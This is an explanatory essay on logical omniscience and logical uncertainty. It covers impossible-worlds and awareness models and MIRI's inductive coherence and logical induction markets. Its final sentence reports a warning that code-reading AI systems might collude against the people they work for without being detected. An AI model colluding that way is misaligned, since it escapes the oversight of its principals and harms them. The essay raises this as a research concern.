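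In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper add reasoning over time to the impossible-worlds approach. Suppose an agent knows p, p ⇒ q and q ⇒ r but has not yet thought about them. If she has time for only one step of reasoning, she can come to know q but not r, which takes a second step. At the start, W' may contain a world where p and p ⇒ q are true and q is not, even though this world is blatantly impossible. Her competence consists in being able to eliminate it. Bjerring's theorem still holds, but it no longer prevents the modeller from describing her.

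In *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, Solaki (2017) developed two systems along these lines. In one, a step of reasoning is a transition between worlds. The other uses impossible worlds, and Solaki extended it to track the resources that reasoning consumes, so that an agent can run out of them before she reaches a conclusion.

Implicit structures already contain a simple version of this idea. As Alice calculates, T becomes stricter and her eight worlds are reduced to four, then two, then one. Halpern and Pucella mention that the agent can recognise more worlds as impossible by devoting more resources to the test, and cite Kate Manne's related 2005 work on how knowledge changes as an agent reflects. But a modeller who wants to predict which worlds disappear next must specify the agent's rules, the order in which she applies them and the resources each step uses. A knowledge algorithm contains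 much of this information, so the dynamic reply brings the impossible-worlds approach closer to algorithmic knowledge.

### Subject matter and awareness

Faster reasoning does not help an agent who lacks the relevant concepts. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) therefore look for a solution that applies to knowledge itself, for any agent. On their account, the content of a sentence includes its topic as well as its truth conditions, so two logically equivalent sentences can differ in content if one is about something the other is not.

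*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. King William III of England could consider whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and r be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p is logically equivalent to "p and (r or not r)", but William could grasp only p. In Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logic, an agent is ignorant of whether a sentence is true if she does not grasp its topic, or if she considers both a world where it is true and a world where it is false. An agent who grasps a tautology's topic is never ignorant of it, so this logic, like awareness generated by basic sentences, does not cover ignorance that comes from limits on computation.

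Even for missing concepts, the original definition of explicit knowledge may count too much as known. An agent in an awareness structure knows any sentence that is true throughout W' and in her awareness set, even if she is unaware of something she would need to work it out. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Kubono and Tojo (2025) give the example of two students in a geometry exam who must say whether an angle x is 30 degrees. Both have learned the necessary theorems, but one is not aware of the exterior angle theorem during the exam, so she never works out that x and another angle of the same triangle add up to 60 degrees. The question makes her aware of the sentence "x is 30 degrees". Since this sentence also follows from what she has learned, Fagin and Halpern's definition implies that she knows the answer.

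Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to treat worlds as indistinguishable for an agent if they differ only in things she is unaware of. Their model of the exam has three worlds:

- w, the actual world, where the intermediate result is true and x is 30 degrees;
- v, where the intermediate result is false but x is still 30 degrees;
- u, where x is not 30 degrees.

The second student cannot tell w from v because she is unaware of the intermediate result. Neither student could tell v from u, because the proof is not available in v. The second student therefore has a chain from w through v to u, where the answer is different, so she does not explicitly know that x is 30 degrees. The first student is aware of the intermediate result and can tell w from v, so she does explicitly know it. In general, an agent explicitly knows a sentence only if she is aware of it and it is true at every world she can reach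 through such a chain.

Given the diagram and the theorems of geometry, neither v nor u could be actual. Kubono and Tojo can treat them as possible worlds because they do not count geometry as part of logic. Alice's eight worlds raise the same issue, since whether a world is impossible depends on which theory it has to be consistent with. The revised definition leaves the agent's reasoning within her concepts intact, so if she explicitly knows p, and p logically implies a sentence she is aware of, she explicitly knows that sentence too. Kubono and Tojo say they are not modelling limited resources, such as those of a chess player who knows all the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

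## How does the paper bear on logical uncertainty research in AI alignment?

Ignorance caused by limited computation also concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. In the mid-2010s its researchers looked for a theory of reasoners who are uncertain about what follows from what they know. They cited Halpern and Pucella's paper for only one point, then took up the different question of which probabilities a reasoner with limited computing power *should* have.

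### Knowing a program but not its output

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, introduce logical uncertainty with the example of a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. A complicated machine inside takes a ball and drops it into one of the output chutes. A reasoner may not know where the ball will come out because she doesn't know which machine is in the box, and standard probability theory handles this case well. She is logically uncertain if she has the machine's complete plans but still doesn't know, because the machine is too complex for her to trace. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that anyone who knows the plans knows everything that follows from them. In 2015 they wrote a report on the topic, *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*. According to the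 abstract in MIRI's *New report*, a logically uncertain reasoner can know both a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs.

MIRI cared about logical uncertainty because it wanted a formal understanding of why an AI system would go on working in situations its designers had never tested. Such a system reasons under logical uncertainty whenever it predicts the consequences of a plan or the effects of running software. If it designs a successor more intelligent than itself, it cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be more intelligent. Soares and Fallenstein did not expect the theory to be practical at first. They compared it to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess in terms of trees and backtracking. Nobody can search the full game tree, but without those concepts it would be hard to explain why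 a chess heuristic works.

Given the machine's plans, only one chute is logically possible. A reasoner who gives each chute a probability of one half therefore gives weight to an impossible outcome, without knowing which one it is. Alice was in the same position when she considered both a world where n is prime and a world where it is not. Soares and Fallenstein ask what such "impossible possibilities" are, and what probabilities they should have at the start. They suggest that, for a limited reasoner, an impossible possibility can be any assignment of truth values to sentences that looks consistent so far, as long as she discards it once she finds a contradiction.

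### The citation record

The clearest link is a sentence in *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), which cites Halpern and Pucella's paper, together with Cozic's, for the point that coherent probabilities describe the knowledge a reasoner might reach if she could think forever. Halpern and Pucella's paper also appears on a reading list about logical uncertainty on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers discuss their work.

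Halpern and Pucella's paper is missing from the long bibliography of *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the best-known result of this research. *Logical Induction* does cite Fagin and Halpern's 1987 paper on awareness, for its early discussion of reasoning with limited resources, as well as the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* and a 2003 book by Halpern. It also cites Hintikka's defence of impossible worlds and Rantala's urn models, but in a list of works on game theory. So alignment researchers knew the tradition Halpern and Pucella belong to but did not build on their theorems about expressive power.

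### Why coherent probabilities are too strong

Coherence is relative to a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that can also express what computer programs do. Probabilities are coherent if they meet two conditions:

- every theorem has probability 1;
- if the theory proves that p and q are not both true, the probability of "p or q" is the probability of p plus the probability of q.

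Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that such probabilities always correspond to weights on complete, consistent extensions of the theory. In Halpern and Pucella's terms, all the weight is on possible worlds, if "possible" means consistent with arithmetic as well as with the truth tables.

Now take a program that runs for a billion steps, prints 7 and stops.

1. A record of the billion steps is a proof, long but finite, that the program prints 7.
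2. "The program prints 7" is therefore a theorem.
3. Coherent probabilities give it probability 1, and give "the program prints 8" probability 0.

Coherent probabilities can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only for sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes. If a program stops, the theory proves or refutes the statement that it has a particular output, so the coherent probability of that statement must be 0 or 1, even if nobody has run the program. Also, no computer can calculate a coherent probability for every sentence.

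### Inductive coherence

Abram Demski proposed in 2012 that a program should compute a series of estimates for each sentence, which become coherent in the limit. A program could do this and still give a sentence arbitrary probabilities until it had run the relevant computation, then switch to 0 or 1. Its estimates would be useless before the computation finished, which is when anyone would need them.

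Garrabrant and colleagues therefore restrict the estimates along the way. Suppose that a program f, given an input n, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Without running f, a reasoner can see that it will not output both 0 and 1 for the same input, so her probabilities for "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" should add up to at most 1. Inductive coherence deals with patterns of this kind. It applies to sequences of sentences that a computer can write down quickly, meaning that it reaches the nth sentence in a time polynomial in n (such as n², but not 2ⁿ). "f(n) = 0" is quick to write down even if f(n) takes centuries to compute. The three conditions are:

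1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence at stage n approaches a limit. For example, the nth sentence could be "f outputs 0 for at least one input up to n".
3. Given three such sequences, if for every n exactly one of the three nth sentences is provably true, their probabilities at stage n approach a total of 1. In the example, the three are "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f outputs neither for input n".

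The third condition matters most. It makes the probabilities of "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" add up to at most about 1 at late stages, even if f(n) would still take far too long to compute. It also applies to any sequence of theorems that a computer can write down quickly. If each theorem is grouped with two copies of a contradiction, exactly one of the three sentences is true. Since the probability of a contradiction approaches 0, the probability of the nth theorem at stage n approaches 1, however long its proof is.

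Inductive coherence differs from Halpern and Pucella's models in how it treats provably equivalent sentences. An awareness structure requires their probabilities to be equal from the start, while an impossible-worlds structure never requires this. Under inductive coherence, the probabilities of equivalent pairs converge over time if a computer can list the pairs quickly.

The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* generates random programs, reads their outputs as lists of claims, and accepts each list unless it finds a contradiction with what it has already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. At stage n the algorithm searches for proofs of inconsistency up to length 2ⁿ. It also rejects a list if there is some sentence for which adding either the sentence or its negation would lead to such a contradiction. In Bjerring's proof about complete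 worlds, the same step brought omniscience back. But the algorithm does not become omniscient, because each stage examines only sentences and proofs of limited length, so an inconsistent list can pass one stage and fail a later one.

Inductive coherence does not account for how often similar sentences are true. A sensible reasoner who cannot compute the 10^100th decimal digit of π would assign a probability of about 10% to its being a 7, because the digits of π seem to be evenly distributed, but none of the three conditions requires this. In April 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that its researchers could solve the two problems with separate algorithms. One respected logical relations between sentences and the other learned how often similar sentences were true, but the two were hard to combine.

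### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* combined them later that year by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at her own prices. If her probabilities for p and "not p" add up to 1.3, as impossible worlds allow, she will pay $1.30 for two shares that are together worth $1.

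Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that rational probabilities should never expose anyone to a certain loss like this. For limited reasoners the standard is too high, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, because a bookmaker can exploit anyone who is ignorant of a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. Garrabrant and colleagues lower the standard by limiting the bookmakers. Their framework has three parts:

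- a market, which sets a price for every sentence each day;
- a slow theorem prover, which on day n might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters;
- traders, which are programs that see the prices so far and have a time polynomial in n to choose their trades for day n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

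Suppose that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and that a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50, the price of nine shares, before then. On day 10 it holds ten shares that cost $5 and are worth $10. It then gains 50 cents a day forever, so the market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences the prover never settles. Suppose "p or q" is a theorem but neither p nor q is provable, and a trader buys ten shares of p at 20 cents each and ten shares of q at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

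| World | Value of the shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| p and q both false | $0 | −$5 |
| exactly one of them true | $10 | +$5 |
| p and q both true | $20 | +$15 |

Until the prover publishes "p or q", the first row counts as possible and the trader might lose $5. Once it is published, that row is ruled out and the trader is certain to gain at least $5, without knowing which of the two sentences is true. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase and gain without limit.

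Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Their algorithm combines the traders and looks for prices at which the combination would make almost no profit. This requires traders to respond continuously to prices, without sudden jumps. Otherwise no price would work for the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it would then be false.

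The digits of π illustrate how a market produces good probabilities when no trader can exploit it. Consider sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7", about digits too far along for the market to compute in time, and assume that no trader can predict them efficiently. If the market kept offering shares in these sentences at 7 cents, a trader could buy them regularly and gain about 3 cents a share on average, because about one in ten would eventually pay $1. If the price stayed at 13 cents, the trader could profit by selling instead. The price in a logical inductor must therefore settle near 10 cents until the market has the resources to compute a particular digit. Similar arguments show that the prices become coherent in the limit and that theorems come to have high prices long before they are proved.

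These guarantees concern the long run. There is no general computable bound on how long the market takes to learn a pattern, and the algorithm is extremely slow. Users also cannot direct it to concentrate on a question that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty".

### Describing probabilities and judging them

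Halpern and Pucella want to know which non-omniscient states a model can represent, including those of people who reason badly. Their weakest probabilistic models permit almost any numbers, so they can't be used to tell good numbers from bad ones. The logical induction criterion can, but it applies only to a whole sequence of prices. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so it could price a contradiction at 90 cents for the first million days.

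An impossible-worlds model can represent each day's prices in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. The market gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any day, and the layered impossible worlds from the proof of Theorem 4.2 can reproduce any finite set of probabilities. Logical induction then restricts how these models may follow one another, but it does not make them better descriptions of people. Alice may misjudge primes in the same way all her life, and a modeller who wants to predict her bets needs to know her actual habits. A price of zero means only that the market has not reached the sentence or has priced it as false, so it does not represent a missing concept.

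The method of valuing trades also resembles Halpern and Pucella's implicit structures, in which a test T removes worlds the agent recognises as impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues use "world" for any assignment of truth values, consistent or not. On day n, they value a trader's holdings in every world that obeys the truth tables and agrees with the theorems published so far. Many of these worlds violate arithmetic in ways the prover has not yet exposed, as most of Alice's eight worlds did. Each new theorem may remove some of them. The analogy has limits. Alice's test can wrongly reject the actual world, but a prover that publishes only truths never rules it out. Alice's worlds also determine what she knows, while those in logical induction determine what a trader might gain or lose. The market's prices need not come from weights on these worlds, and on a given day they may violate even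 the truth tables.

Impossible worlds might be more directly useful for decisions. A deterministic program will take only one action, so considering what would happen if it took another means reasoning about something logically impossible. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that it is easy to imagine tails when a coin has landed heads, but hard to imagine different mathematical facts. Mathematicians nevertheless reason about such cases. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have described elliptic curves with unusual properties. Now that the theorem has been proved, classical logic permits any answer, because everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give sensible answers while a question is still unsettled, but they have not proved this. They cite work on the problem by philosophers,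 including Bjerring.

### Logical uncertainty in 2026

Recent work on AI safety still needs an account of logical uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that only estimates probabilities. Some of the statements it evaluates are about its own estimates, for example, that a particular probability lies between two given values. Enough computation would settle such a statement, so an omniscient predictor would always assign it a probability of 0 or 1. The proposal instead allows intermediate probabilities that reflect limited computing resources.

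Other research, such as *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), examines the limits of what anyone can require of a computable reasoner. Logical induction already faces one such limit. Ideally, a reasoner who has seen every instance of a true generalisation about numbers would become certain of the generalisation. But in 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computable process can approach probabilities that satisfy this requirement together with a weak form of coherence and the rule that a reasoner should not be certain of anything without proof.

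*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty and applies it to programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that its opponent will cooperate. If the budget runs out, the only result is that FairBot has found no proof. A logical inductor could instead give "my opponent will cooperate" a probability and revise it while the search continues. This could help AI systems cooperate, but *Math for AI safety* also warns that systems able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect.
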